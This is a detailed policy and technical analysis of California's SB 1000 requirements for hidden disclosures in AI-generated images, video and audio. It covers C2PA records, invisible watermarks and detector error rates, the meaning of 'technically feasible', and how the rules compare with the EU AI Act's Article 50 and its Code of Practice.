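Fernhill would probably fail the standards test. Nothing in its design follows published rules that another company could build to, so it is hard to call the disclosure compliant with any standard, and it does not interoperate with other systems. Fernhill could correctly say that watermarking is a widely recognized industry practice, but that does not make it a standard, because two companies can both use watermarks and still be unable to read each other's.

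Fernhill's best argument comes from the bill's findings, which call for "technologically agnostic" legislation and describe provenance technology as still developing. A public lawyer who insisted on C2PA would be favoring one technology. This is a good argument for letting providers choose among standards, but it does not show that a provider may do without one. The next finding encourages "widely accepted technical standards" and interoperability.

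Fernhill could also argue that its checking tool makes the watermark interoperable, because anyone can upload a picture and read the result. The structure of the Act counts against this, because it lists compatibility with the provider's own tool as a separate requirement, immediately before the one about standards. If a working tool satisfied both, the requirement about standards would add nothing. Treating the two requirements as distinct also fits Becker's complaint about private formats.

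The answer could be different for a watermark that many companies share. If several large AI companies agreed on one design and published it so that anyone could build a detector, the industry might come to recognize it as a standard. The watermark could then pass the test for disclosures even without a standards body's approval.

Fernhill could also keep its watermark and connect it to a C2PA record. The C2PA specification allows a watermark to contain a reference to a record stored elsewhere, and since version 2.2 C2PA has published a common method for software to look up such records. Fernhill could fairly claim to be interoperable if it let other companies' software send pictures to its detector and returned the record in the standard format. Without access to the detector, other companies couldn't find the record, even if it followed every C2PA rule.

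## Permanence and invisible watermarks

Fernhill has a good reason to use a watermark even if it also adopts C2PA records. Under the chaptered text, which CalMatters reproduces, the disclosure in Dana's picture must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". The older wording, as restated in a California Legislature analysis, did not include "or tamper with". The Assembly committee's June analysis does not mention the added words in its list of changes, so we can only infer their purpose.

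Deleting Fernhill's name from the file removes the disclosure, whereas replacing the name with "Brightwater" tampers with it. Under the old wording, a disclosure that anybody could rewrite might have complied as long as nobody could delete it.

The new words fit digital signatures awkwardly, because a signature makes changes to a record easy to detect rather than hard to make. Fernhill would have to argue that a record is difficult to tamper with if nobody can change it without breaking the signature. A court would probably agree, since on a stricter reading no metadata could qualify, including the C2PA records that platforms will have to read. The criterion arguably does not cover forgery, such as copying Fernhill's mark onto a genuine photograph, because the copying leaves the disclosure in Dana's picture intact.

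The Act also does not specify for whom removal must be difficult. SB 1000's findings call for provenance information that is "resilient to common transformations", which suggests it must survive ordinary handling such as compression. But "extraordinarily difficult" more naturally describes an obstacle to deliberate removal. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report from January 2026, Young, Vaughan and colleagues interpreted the older text in this stronger sense and called its requirement "not technically feasible". They pointed out that novices can erase visible labels and that skilled attackers can remove even the best invisible marks. Providers can still comply with the Act, because the whole duty applies only as far as is technically feasible.

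### The "maximally indelible" watermark of 2024

An earlier California bill, AB 3211, which Assemblymember Wicks introduced in February 2024, would have required an imperceptible and "maximally indelible" watermark in AI-generated content, including text. The June 2024 version, the California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024), defined a maximally indelible watermark as one designed to be "as difficult to remove as possible" using the best current methods and following industry standards. The Assembly passed the bill, but it went to the Senate's inactive file on 31 August 2024 and never became law.

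Under AB 3211, a provider that used the best available watermarking method would have complied even if someone later found a way to remove the mark. SB 1000 instead sets a standard for how well the disclosure must resist removal, and lets the provider choose any method that meets it.

In *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill*, Dean Ball, then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, objected that the 2024 wording made compliance a "constantly moving target". He asked whether every company would have to switch if researchers found a better method six months after the industry had settled on one. He also complained that the bill put durability ahead of every other goal, including privacy and ease of use. The first objection also applies to SB 1000, because what is technically feasible changes too. The second applies less, because a provider could choose a slightly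 weaker mark that spoils fewer pictures and still claim that it is extraordinarily difficult to remove, as SB 1000 requires, but could hardly claim that it is as difficult to remove "as possible", as the 2024 wording required.

AB 3211 was more practical than SB 1000 because it had two rules that SB 1000 lacks. The first set an order of priority for content too small to hold all the required information, starting with the fact that the content was synthetic and then the provider's name. The second required providers to test, before releasing a system and every year afterwards, whether people could easily remove its watermarks or add false ones to real content.

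### Why metadata is not enough

A signed C2PA record meets the permanence criterion well for alteration but badly for removal. Nobody can change the record undetected without a trusted signing key, but taking a screenshot is enough to lose it. Ball wrote that it was "trivial to remove or change" C2PA metadata, which is right about removal but overlooks the signature. Young and colleagues also list easy removal as a limitation of C2PA records, and their admission is more credible because Microsoft helped found C2PA.

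Even honest editing causes trouble, as Dana's crop showed. WITNESS told Becker that expecting a Content Credential to persist unchanged through such an edit "asks for something the technology cannot do".

An invisible watermark has roughly the opposite strengths: it is durable but small, and a detector can only estimate whether it is present.

### How a learned watermark works

Older watermarks follow fixed formulas, but most newer ones use machine learning. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Google DeepMind built for Google's AI images. The system uses two neural networks. The encoder hides a string of bits (zeros and ones) in a picture without visibly changing it, and the decoder tries to recover the bits from a picture.

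Engineers train the two networks together. Between the encoder and the decoder, the training software edits the picture at random, for example by compressing it or changing its colors. It then adjusts both networks so that the decoder makes fewer mistakes. In simplified notation, the goal is to

minimize the average of *error*(*decoder*(*edit*(*encoder*(*x*, *c*))), *c*), while keeping *d*(*x*, *encoder*(*x*, *c*)) ≤ *ε*.

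Here *x* is the original picture, *c* is the string of bits, *d* measures how different the marked picture looks from the original, and *ε* is the largest difference the designers will accept. Because the networks are trained on a particular set of edits, they may perform badly on edits outside that set.

SynthID's decoder produces a separate score for whether the picture contains a watermark. If the score is above a threshold, the detector reports a watermark. Gowal and colleagues also describe a third result, besides "watermarked" and "not watermarked", in which the detector abstains because the evidence is unclear.

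Other methods add the mark while the AI model is generating the picture, often in the random noise the model starts from. This can avoid any loss of quality, but it ties the watermark to one kind of model. Google chose to mark finished pictures instead, so one system could cover all its present and future models.

### How often a detector is wrong

Suppose Fernhill puts the same 32-bit code in every picture. The decoder returns 32 bits even from an unmarked photograph, and the detector compares them with Fernhill's code. If each bit behaves like an independent toss of a fair coin, all 32 will match by chance in about one of every 4.3 billion (2<sup>32</sup>) unmarked photographs.

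Edits flip some of a watermark's bits, so a detector that required a perfect match would miss many real marks. Suppose the detector allows up to four wrong bits in a 32-bit code. One string matches the code exactly, 32 strings differ from it in one bit, 496 in two, 4,960 in three and 35,960 in four, for a total of 41,449 acceptable strings. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 41,449/2<sup>32</sup>, or about 1 in 104,000, which amounts to about 9,650 false alarms per billion unmarked images.

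The table also shows the benefit of this tolerance, assuming that an edit has a 5% chance of flipping each bit of a real mark.

| Wrong bits allowed | False alarms per billion unmarked images | Edited marks that the detector finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 19% |
| 1 | 8 | 52% |
| 2 | 123 | 79% |
| 3 | 1,278 | 93% |
| 4 | 9,650 | 98% |

Fernhill might want to give every picture its own code, because the Act requires a unique identifier, but that would make false matches more likely. If it had issued a million codes, an unmarked photograph would have a million chances to match one. With four wrong bits allowed, the photograph would match nearly ten codes on average, so the detector would be useless. Even if the detector required an exact match, about one unmarked photograph in 4,300 would set off a false alarm. Fernhill would need a much longer code or a separate signal for whether a mark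 is present, both of which SynthID has.

Gowal and colleagues warn that the bits a decoder returns for unmarked pictures usually do not behave like fair coin flips, so the calculated rate can be misleading. They recommend running the detector on a large set of unmarked pictures and setting the threshold from the scores. If only one in a thousand of those pictures scores as high as a new picture, the chance that an unmarked picture would score that high is about 0.1%. To support a claim of one false alarm in 104,000, a provider would need more than 100,000 unmarked pictures, and they would have to resemble the ones people check.

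### Capacity, visibility and durability

Making a watermark hold more bits usually makes it more visible or less durable. StegaStamp, a 100-bit method from 2020, withstands noise and color changes very well, but it produced the most visible flaws in a study by Gowal and colleagues. The study collected 10,000 ratings for each method, half for marked pictures and half for unmarked ones. Raters looked for flaws without an original to compare against, as an ordinary viewer would. SynthID-O, the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners, added the fewest flaws while holding 136 bits.

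*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev et al., 2026) compared 32 watermarking methods and found that recent ones hold more bits with less visible damage. More capacity improved durability only up to a point, and a 1,024-bit method was no more durable than others with far fewer bits. At the other extreme, a single wrong bit can ruin detection of a 10-bit watermark.

Some images have little room for an invisible watermark. Gowal and colleagues had trouble watermarking logos in a few flat colors, sparse drawings and black-and-white photographs, and they suggest that a provider can decide not to mark a nearly uniform image. The Act has no exception for such images, so a provider that left them unmarked would have to show that marking them was not technically feasible.

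Even SynthID-O's 136 bits hold only 17 characters of ordinary text. "Fernhill 20261010" would fill that space, leaving no room for the system's name, the time or an identifier.

### Audio and video

A detector can check many frames of a video, so a mark that compression has damaged in one frame may still be readable in others. People may extract short clips, so the mark also has to repeat throughout the video. Cutting or speeding up an audio recording shifts the timing that a detector may rely on, and using a phone to record it from a loudspeaker adds noise and echoes.

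A video may also need two watermarks, one in the pictures and one in the sound. If someone takes an AI-generated voice from a marked video and plays it over real footage, a watermark in the original pictures won't show that the voice is AI-generated.

Watermarking is easier to fit into the production of audio and video in one respect, because a provider can add the watermark while the system is still generating the rest of the file, whereas an image normally has to be finished first. Gowal and colleagues found less research on audio and video than on images, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. Speech watermarks do not seem safer from attack. Young and colleagues cite research in which people removed them almost completely with little loss of sound quality.

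### Tests with ordinary edits

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O and several rival watermarks on 10,000 photographs with 30 common edits, including brightness changes, rotations, photo filters and added text. They applied each edit once at a random strength and once at its strongest setting. They set the detection thresholds to falsely flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures, on average across the strongest edits. The table compares SynthID-O with StegaStamp and with WAM, a 32-bit method from Meta that came second overall.

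| Edits | SynthID-O detected | WAM detected | StegaStamp detected | SynthID-O bits recovered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All types, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% | About 72% | 99.59% |
| All types, strongest | 99.72% | 83.37% | About 67% | 98.07% |
| Several edits combined, strongest | 98.06% | 55.96% | About 27% | 89.46% |

SynthID-O's results are excellent, but the last column matters to a provider that relies on a code. At 89.46% bit accuracy, about 14 of the 136 bits are wrong on average. The detector can still detect the watermark, but it may not be able to identify the picture from the code. The test did not use error correction, which adds redundant bits so that software can repair some mistakes. This would help, but it would leave fewer bits for the code itself.

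A 0.1% false alarm rate is also high for a public tool, because it would mean a million false alarms per billion unmarked images. In addition, Google was testing its own product on edits it had chosen.

Abud and colleagues ran a broader comparison, applying 34 kinds of alteration to pictures from two collections and processing more than 2.8 million images. They set thresholds to target a false alarm rate of 0.01%, which they calculated by assuming fair, independent bits. Gowal and colleagues criticize that assumption, but it affects the exact scores more than the general pattern.

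Many recent watermarks survived moderate compression, blur, brightness changes and small crops. But many otherwise durable marks failed when someone rotated the picture by anything other than a right angle, as when straightening a tilted horizon. Some methods avoid this by including a way to detect the rotation.

AI editing caused the greatest losses. When a generative model redraws a picture, it can replace the fine detail that held the watermark. Brightwater's editor could therefore erase Fernhill's watermark from Dana's picture without anyone intending it. The risk is smaller if the editor changes only the pixels around the man.

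The watermark Brightwater adds as its own required disclosure could also erase Fernhill's if both companies licensed the same watermarking product. Abud and colleagues found that marks from different methods often coexist, but that most methods cannot mark the same picture twice without losing the first mark. Methods that use a secret key can avoid this if each company has its own key. A shared industry watermark would help with the Act's standards test, but the industry would need to plan for marks overwriting each other.

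### Deliberate removal and forgery

Watermarks do much worse against deliberate attacks. Young and colleagues cite research that removed invisible watermarks almost perfectly with minimal damage to the picture. They expect the most capable attackers, such as those working for governments, to defeat signed records, watermarks and fingerprints. In Abud and colleagues' tests, no watermark withstood every kind of attack.

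Abud and colleagues had more success with marks that the AI model adds during generation, and Gaussian Shading was among the best of these. However, *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) reports that one removal attack made the detectors for four such methods ineffective, including Gaussian Shading. A watermark's ranking therefore depends heavily on which attacks researchers try. The paper also proposes a new method that resisted the same attacks, but that is weak evidence that it would resist attacks designed specifically for it.

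Forgery worked about as well as removal. The same paper reports that attackers with only one marked picture could make detectors classify unmarked pictures as watermarked with high confidence. Forgery is arguably more damaging than removal, because a picture that has lost its watermark looks like any other unmarked picture, while a forged watermark gives people a technical reason to dismiss a real photograph as fake.

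SynthID's designers try to prevent forgery by making each watermark depend on the picture's content, so that a mark taken from one picture is less likely to work in another. They acknowledge that perfect security is impossible, and aim to make large-scale attacks require too many resources for outsiders who cannot inspect the system.

That aim is probably the most that "extraordinarily difficult" can mean in practice. The best watermarks can meet it against someone with an ordinary phone, but published evidence does not show that any can meet it against an expert. A provider whose watermark disappears under light compression would have a much weaker defense, because better methods exist.

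### A watermark that leads to a signed record

Fernhill does not have to choose between a detailed record that is easy to lose and a durable mark that holds almost nothing. It can combine them:

1. Fernhill signs a C2PA record for Dana's picture, attaches it to the file and keeps a copy in a database.
2. Its software puts a short identifier for that record in the picture as a watermark.
3. If the attached record disappears, a checking tool reads the identifier and retrieves the copy.
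4. The tool checks the signature and compares the hash in the record with the picture.

Young and colleagues studied how reliable this design would be if a provider also kept fingerprints of its pictures. They identified 60 possible combinations of results from checking the record, the watermark and the fingerprint. Only 20 gave high confidence, and in those, either the attached record was valid and matched the file, or the watermark led to a stored record that matched the file.

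The second situation is less common than it may sound, because the hash matches only if the signed content is unchanged. The design works very well when a website deletes the metadata but does not alter the picture. After Dana's crop, the watermark can still lead to Fernhill's record, but the hash no longer matches. The tool cannot tell from the mismatch whether someone trimmed an edge or replaced a face.

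Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results. This would block many forgeries, since a forged watermark leads to a record for some other picture, but it would hide the correct answer for Dana's cropped picture. They also suggest displaying small copies of the original images where possible. A reader who saw Fernhill's original beside the cropped version could easily see that only the edges were missing, provided the tool made clear that the file had changed.

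The Act's link option suits this design because the watermark does not have to hold the required details. If the watermark has no room for a full web address, it can carry a code, and the provider's verification tool can supply the address. The Act separately requires the disclosure to work with that tool, so lawmakers must have expected software to help read it. This supports treating the code as a link, although a government lawyer could object that a code no browser can open is not one.

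The larger risk, as with any link, is that the record it points to will disappear. Young and colleagues include missing records among the failures that can leave a picture's origin undetermined. A provider that relies on lookup should therefore treat the database as part of the disclosure, and could ask another organization to keep a second copy.

### When the watermark and the record disagree

When content carries two marks, they can contradict each other. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, produced pictures with a valid C2PA record attributing them to a human author and a watermark identifying them as AI-generated. Each mark passed its own check. They did this with standard editing processes that left out one piece of information, an omission the C2PA specification allows, and without breaking any cryptography.

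They then tested a procedure that checks the record and the watermark together. It classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including images that had undergone realistic changes. This is strong evidence that a tool can detect such contradictions when it can read both the record and the watermark. A tool that cannot read Fernhill's watermark would still read only the record and report that a person made the picture.

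A watermark and a provenance record can disagree without anyone lying. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a genuine photograph. A checker that reads only the watermark may report that the picture is AI-generated, while a full record would show that the AI tool changed one small area. The record is the better guide in that case, but the watermark was the better guide in the experiment by Nemecek and colleagues. Always preferring one would therefore fail in some cases, so it would be safer to show both results and explain the conflict.

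SB 1000 does not specify which mark should prevail. Its findings include a warning about conflicts between visible and hidden information, but not about conflicts between two hidden disclosures. It is also unclear whether someone who adds a false record has tampered with Fernhill's disclosure, because the watermark is still there and correct.

### What providers embed

The best baseline for what companies did before the Act took effect is an audit of 50 popular image generators. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) made at least two images with each system, searched the files for marks and read the providers' documentation. They found machine-readable marks in 19 systems (38%), five of which marked only some of their images. Twelve systems used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark; only Google's Gemini used both.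 The table shows how the marks of some better-known systems would compare with SB 1000's permanence criterion.

| System | Mark found in the 2025 audit | Main weakness under the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Invisible watermark and metadata | Skilled attackers may remove the watermark |
| ChatGPT, Firefly, Runway, Bing Image Creator, Le Chat | C2PA record | Easy to remove |
| Midjourney, xAI, Ideogram, Canva | Other metadata | Easy to remove, and to alter if unsigned |
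| DreamStudio | Invisible watermark | Little room for the required details |
| Craiyon | None, apart from a visible label | No hidden disclosure |

None of the 50 systems had both a C2PA record and an invisible watermark that the researchers could detect. The real number may have been higher, because the researchers had detectors for only two families of watermark and could have missed a private one that a company had not mentioned. Eight of the ten large companies in the sample that ran their own models marked their images, a much higher share than among the rest. Small apps often used models from those companies without passing on the marks.

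Gowal and colleagues reported that by October 2025 Google was putting SynthID in all its AI-generated imagery and had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. They also reported that OpenAI had announced an invisible watermark for images and audio but had not released it. Meta had published watermarking models for images, video and audio, and Microsoft had published one for images, but publishing a model does not mean a company uses it in its products. Google competes with all three companies, so its account of them is less reliable than its account of its own system.

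Those practices predate the Act's start in August 2026. A provider that still adds only ordinary, unsigned metadata would now find it very hard to meet the permanence criterion, since better methods were already in use in 2025. The change is greatest for the small apps in the audit. Many of them added no mark at all, and since SB 1000 removed the user threshold, a small audience no longer exempts the company behind an app that Californians can use.

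## What "technically feasible" limits

Under the chaptered text, which CalMatters reproduces, a provider must include the hidden disclosure "to the extent it is technically feasible". The Act does not define that phrase. It now limits every requirement for the disclosure, from the provider's name to the disclosure's permanence, while in the 2024 text it limited only parts of the duty.

### How the phrase moved

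The 2024 text published by the California Legislature required a latent disclosure outright and listed four criteria for it, only two of which had a qualifier.

| Part of the duty | Qualifier in the 2024 text | Qualifier in SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Including a disclosure at all | None | Technically feasible |
| Conveying the required details | Technically feasible and reasonable | Technically feasible |
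| Working with the provider's checking tool | None | Technically feasible |
| Following industry standards | None | Technically feasible |
| Permanence | Technically feasible | Technically feasible |

Dropping "reasonable" makes the rule on the required details stricter, but three other parts of the duty became less strict. In September 2026, for example, a provider had no excuse if its own checking tool could not read its disclosure. Now it can argue that compatibility was not technically feasible.

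The change does more than clarify the duty, because three parts of the duty had no qualifier to clarify. The California Assembly's privacy committee nevertheless described the change as a clarification in June. The committee quoted the word "reasonable" in its summary of existing law but did not list its removal among the changes.

### All the criteria or as many as possible

Suppose Fernhill can put every required detail in a signed record but cannot make any disclosure extraordinarily difficult to remove. Its lawyers could argue that it owes no disclosure at all, because the Act calls for one that "meets all of the following criteria" and meeting all four is not feasible. They could add that lawmakers had previously qualified individual criteria and deliberately chose to qualify the whole duty instead.

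A city attorney would answer that Fernhill must meet each criterion as far as it can. This is the better reading because "to the extent" describes a degree, and a legislature that wanted an all-or-nothing rule would more naturally have written "if". SB 1000's findings use almost the same phrase about making provenance information "accurate, accessible, and resilient", and each of those qualities is a matter of degree. The committee also wrote that the disclosure "requirements" apply only to the extent "they" are feasible, which suggests assessing the feasibility of each requirement separately.

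The all-or-nothing reading would also leave the law with very little effect. If a court agreed with Young and colleagues that permanence is not feasible, no provider would have to write even its own name in a file, though many companies were already doing so in 2025. Lawmakers are unlikely to have intended that result when they passed an urgency bill.

The criteria can conflict, as when a watermark that holds more information survives fewer edits. SB 1000 does not rank them, so measuring each criterion separately does not determine which should take priority.

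Moving the phrase may also change who has the burden of proof. Courts often expect a defendant who relies on an exception to prove that it applies. Because the phrase now opens the sentence that creates the duty, a provider could argue that feasibility is part of the duty, and that the city attorney must therefore prove a better disclosure was possible.

### Whose abilities count

The text gives little support to another argument a provider could make, that a good disclosure is feasible for Google but not for a company of three people. The standard is whether something "is technically feasible", not whether the provider is able to do it. The findings also base the need for flexible legislation on the fact that the technology "is still developing", not on some developers' lack of skill or money.

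The strongest evidence that feasibility does not depend on a provider's own resources is that SB 1000 removed the threshold of one million users. If it did depend on them, many of the small developers the bill brought under the Act could escape it by arguing that they were small. Becker had argued that they could afford standard provenance data.

Feasibility probably depends on the state of the art, and the products other companies already sell are good evidence of it. According to ComplexDiscovery's *California's AI Transparency Act arrives alongside Europe's Article 50* (2026), Tech Times found on 2 August that OpenAI, Google, Adobe, Meta and Stability AI had shipped C2PA records or SynthID watermarks, but could find neither in Midjourney's output. ComplexDiscovery rightly cautions that a missing mark does not prove a violation. Still, it would be hard for a company whose images lack marks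 to argue that marking them was not feasible when other companies already do it.

Whether a method counts as technically feasible is less clear when only a competitor has it. A watermark that anyone can license is feasible in the ordinary sense, even if the license is expensive, but one that exists only in another company's laboratory is not feasible for anyone else, however well it works.

### Whether cost still matters

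The law never let providers use cost as a general excuse. In the 2024 text, "reasonable" applied only to the required details, so a provider could not use it to defend a weak watermark. SB 1000 removes even that limited argument and leaves only "technically", which refers to engineering rather than budgets. Under Washington's new law, by contrast, commercial reasonableness also matters.

I would not expect a court to ignore cost completely, though.

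A watermark that cost $100 in computing per picture would be possible, but few people would call it feasible. Speed can also limit feasibility, because a method that takes a minute per image cannot mark live video. Ordinary expenses, such as a signing certificate or a server for linked records, are a much weaker reason to call a disclosure infeasible.

The deleted word "reasonable" could also have protected privacy. A small service whose time stamps might identify its users could once have argued that recording the exact minute was not reasonable. Recording it is plainly feasible, so the service now has to rely on the Act not specifying how precise a time stamp must be.

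### A hobbyist, a phone call and an imperfect watermark

If "technically feasible" were read as all-or-nothing, a hobbyist who offers a modified open-source image generator on her website could leave its pictures unmarked because she cannot make a mark permanent. If only her own skills counted, a line of plain metadata might be enough. On the better reading, she must use the tools available, including free software for C2PA records and published watermarking models.

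If people download a developer's generator and run it on their own computers, the program would need to contain her secret signing key. Anyone who extracted the key could sign false records in her name. Secure signing is therefore infeasible in this setup, whatever her budget, but she could still build in a watermark.

Suppose a company translates phone calls and speaks the translation in an AI voice. An ordinary phone call carries sound but no metadata, so a C2PA record is not feasible. A short, repeated watermark that links to a web page with the details may be feasible, if it survives the call's compression. If it does not survive, the company probably does not have to include a latent disclosure in the call itself. But if the company lets customers save a recording, it can attach a full C2PA record to that file.

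Fernhill's watermark survives cropping but not deliberate removal. That alone should not put Fernhill in breach, because no watermark in the tests by Abud and colleagues withstood every attack. Fernhill's position would be weaker if a product on the market resisted attacks that its own watermark did not, or if it had skipped the signed record. Fernhill also cannot settle the question permanently, because the Act refers to what "is" feasible. A watermark that was good enough in 2026 may not be good enough for pictures that Fernhill's system makes in 2029.

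SB 1000 does not direct any agency to explain "technically feasible." It requires the Attorney General to set up a way to receive reports about noncompliant licensees, but not to publish guidance on feasibility. In August, ComplexDiscovery still listed the first enforcement action in California or the European Union as something to watch for. Any ruling from before 30 September would have interpreted the old wording. European officials have written much more about "technically feasible."

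### Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated or manipulated images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as such. Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". When judging feasibility, providers may consider the limits of each type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

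European law puts the "technically feasible" qualifier in the second sentence, after an unqualified duty to mark. In that respect, it resembles California's 2024 text more than it resembles SB 1000. A provider in Europe therefore cannot easily argue that it is exempt from marking because it cannot make a perfect mark.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) call feasibility "an objective notion" that does not depend on a provider's resources. It does depend on the system's architecture, which fits the case of the downloaded generator. Providers do not have to use methods that are still experimental or not yet on the market, but they must keep adapting as the technology improves.

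Cost matters in Europe, but the guidelines compare it with the benefit to the public, not with the provider's bank balance. They allow three narrow concessions:

- Metadata alone may be enough for a closed product, such as a car's navigation system, if its output cannot leave the product.
- Strictly technical output needs no mark if only a limited, predefined group of professionals within the provider's and deployer's organizations will see it and safeguards prevent wider use.
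- Live content that nobody records, stores or passes on may go unmarked if marking is not feasible and the people exposed to it know that AI is involved.

The last concession could cover the translated phone call. California might reach the same result through the phrase "technically feasible", but without requiring anyone to tell the listener. The concession for technical output is much narrower than the exemption for business customers that TechNet wanted in California.

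The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Their formal status is also slightly unclear. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, postponed formal adoption until all the language versions were ready. The Commission's web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), describes the guidelines as adopted, but by 5 November it offered them in 23 of the 24 official languages, with Romanian missing.

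### The European Code of Practice

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 10 June 2026) is based on the view that no single marking method yet meets all four of Article 50(2)'s requirements for content that can spread online. Companies that sign the code therefore agree to mark images, video and audio with at least digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark, because it cannot carry metadata, and very short text needs none. A company may use a single method if it can prove that the method works at least as well.

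The code does not name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), which promotes it, argues that C2PA is the only technology that meets the criteria for signed metadata.

The code requires marks to withstand ordinary handling, including compression, screenshots, cropping, rotation, and printing and scanning, as far as the state of the art allows. Companies must also test their marks against plausible attempts to remove, copy or alter them. The code sets no minimum score for withstanding either ordinary handling or attacks. Fernhill's watermark could pass if Fernhill had tested it against attacks and could show that no available method did better.

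Small companies have lighter paperwork and training duties but must meet the same marking standard. Those with fewer than one million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee to very heavy users of a costly detection tool, but regulators, journalists, researchers and some other groups must always have free access. Charging the fee could violate California's Act, which requires a tool "at no cost to the user". European fines have a lower cap for small firms, at 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower.

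The European Commission has assessed the code as adequate, so signing it is a recognized way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that do not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. About 190 organizations had signed by the end of July, roughly half of them small and recent companies (European Commission, 2026). Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the section on marking. Their commitments would make it harder for a similar company to claim in a California court that two layers are infeasible, although they do not bind the court.

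### How closely the rules match

In August, Senator Josh Becker published a statement by Kalina Bontcheva, Dino Pedreschi and Christian Riess, who led the drafting of the code's section on marking. They credited California's law with an "instrumental role" in their work and said the European marking and detection rules "are aligned with" it. They were referring to the Act as it stood before SB 1000. The table compares the European rules with the revised Act.

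| Subject | California after SB 1000 | Article 50(2), the guidelines and the code | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Images, video and audio | Images, video, audio and text | Partial |
| Method | Any that meets the criteria | Usually signed metadata and a watermark | Partial |
| Required details | Provider, system and version, time, identifier, created or altered | Whether AI generated or manipulated the content, with a time stamp where possible | Weak |
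| Durability | Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with | Able to withstand common edits, and tested against attacks | Close |
| Standards | Widely recognized industry standards | Established standards for metadata; a way to connect watermark detectors by 2 February 2027 | Close |
| Exempt edits | Eight listed kinds | Standard editing and insubstantial changes | Partial |
| Assistive technology | Exempt until 2029 | Exempt if it only conveys a person's own input | Partial |
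| Visible label | No duty to offer one | Code encourages providers to offer one | Weak |
| Feasibility | Limits the whole duty | Limits the quality of the marks | Partial |

The drafters were right that the general approaches are aligned, but they differ greatly in what a mark must convey. The European code only encourages companies to record the names of the provider and the system, both of which California requires. A European mark could therefore satisfy the code while conveying little more than that AI made the content.

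SB 1000 moved California closer to Europe by covering altered content and exempting small edits, but the two exemptions still differ. The European guidelines exempt removing dust spots and leveling a horizon, neither of which is on California's list. California exempts every crop, whereas the guidelines exempt only "minor cropping" and treat edits that change the meaning as substantial. An AI crop that cuts out one of two fighting men could therefore need a mark in Europe but not in California.

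The code also addresses a question that California's law leaves open, which is what Brightwater must do with Fernhill's record when it edits Fernhill's picture. Companies that sign the code must use their best efforts to keep recognizable metadata marks already in a file. If Brightwater signed, it would have to try to preserve Fernhill's record and could replace it only where accuracy or another legitimate purpose required that.

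Article 50 and California's original rules both took effect on 2 August 2026. However, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that Mayer Brown (2026) dates to 27 July, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to meet the marking and detection duties. SB 1000 had no grace period, so a hobbyist who launched an image generator in 2025 had until December to comply in Europe, but in California the duty applied to her on the day Newsom signed the bill.

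## How verification tools and online platforms read the disclosure

People can't see the disclosure in Dana's picture, so it helps them only if software reads it and displays the result. The Act requires each covered provider to offer a tool that does this. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must also look for origin data and show it to their users. The platform rules will probably reach more people, because users won't have to look for a tool. In the summer, KQED quoted a Starling Lab researcher who also expected the platform rules to have "a larger effect on our information economy".

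### From "detectable by" to "compatible with"

The 2024 text from the California Legislature required a disclosure to be "detectable by" the provider's AI detection tool. The chaptered text of SB 1000, which CalMatters reproduces, instead requires it to be "compatible with" the provider's disclosure verification tool. The committee analyses do not explain the new wording.

A disclosure is "detectable" if the tool finds the mark when someone submits the picture. "Compatible" means only that the disclosure and the tool can work together. That term better describes a watermark that links to a signed record in a database, because most of that disclosure is outside the file.

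The new wording could also be weaker. Suppose Fernhill's tool misses the watermark in one of every five pictures that come straight from Fernhill's system. Under the old text, a city attorney could argue that those disclosures were not detectable. Fernhill could now reply that the watermark and the tool are compatible because they share a format. I doubt this reply would succeed, since the tool must still let people "assess" whether Fernhill's system made a picture, and a tool that misses a fifth of unaltered pictures does that badly.

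The tool's change of name matters less, because the new name describes the same basic job more accurately. The 2024 text already required embedded disclosures that the tool could find, although the Center for AI and Digital Policy, in a letter that the California Legislature printed in June, praised the bill for moving from "passive detection to active and embedded disclosure".

### What the tool must do

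A provider's tool must

- be free and open to the public;
- let people assess whether the provider's system created an image, video or recording, or altered it by more than a minor modification;
- show any system provenance data that it detects, but no personal information without the person's consent;
- accept an uploaded file or a web address;
- let other software use it without a visit to the provider's website, for example through an application programming interface (API).

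With an API, a newspaper could automatically send every picture from its readers to Fernhill's tool. The provider must also collect feedback on how well the tool works and use it in any attempt to improve the tool.

The Act requires a tool that "allows a user to upload content or provide" a web address. A provider could read "or" as permission to offer only one of these options. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), a law firm's note on the earlier text, treats both as mandatory. That reading is somewhat better because the sentence describes what the user may do, so the choice seems to be the user's.

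The Act is less clear on how much a tool must report about other companies. Dana's edited picture may contain Fernhill's record as well as Brightwater's. Brightwater's tool must show "any" system provenance data "that is detected in the content", which includes Fernhill's record if the tool detects it. But the Act does not expressly require the tool to look for other companies' records, so Brightwater could build one that ignores them and never shows that AI created the whole market scene.

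### What a negative result means

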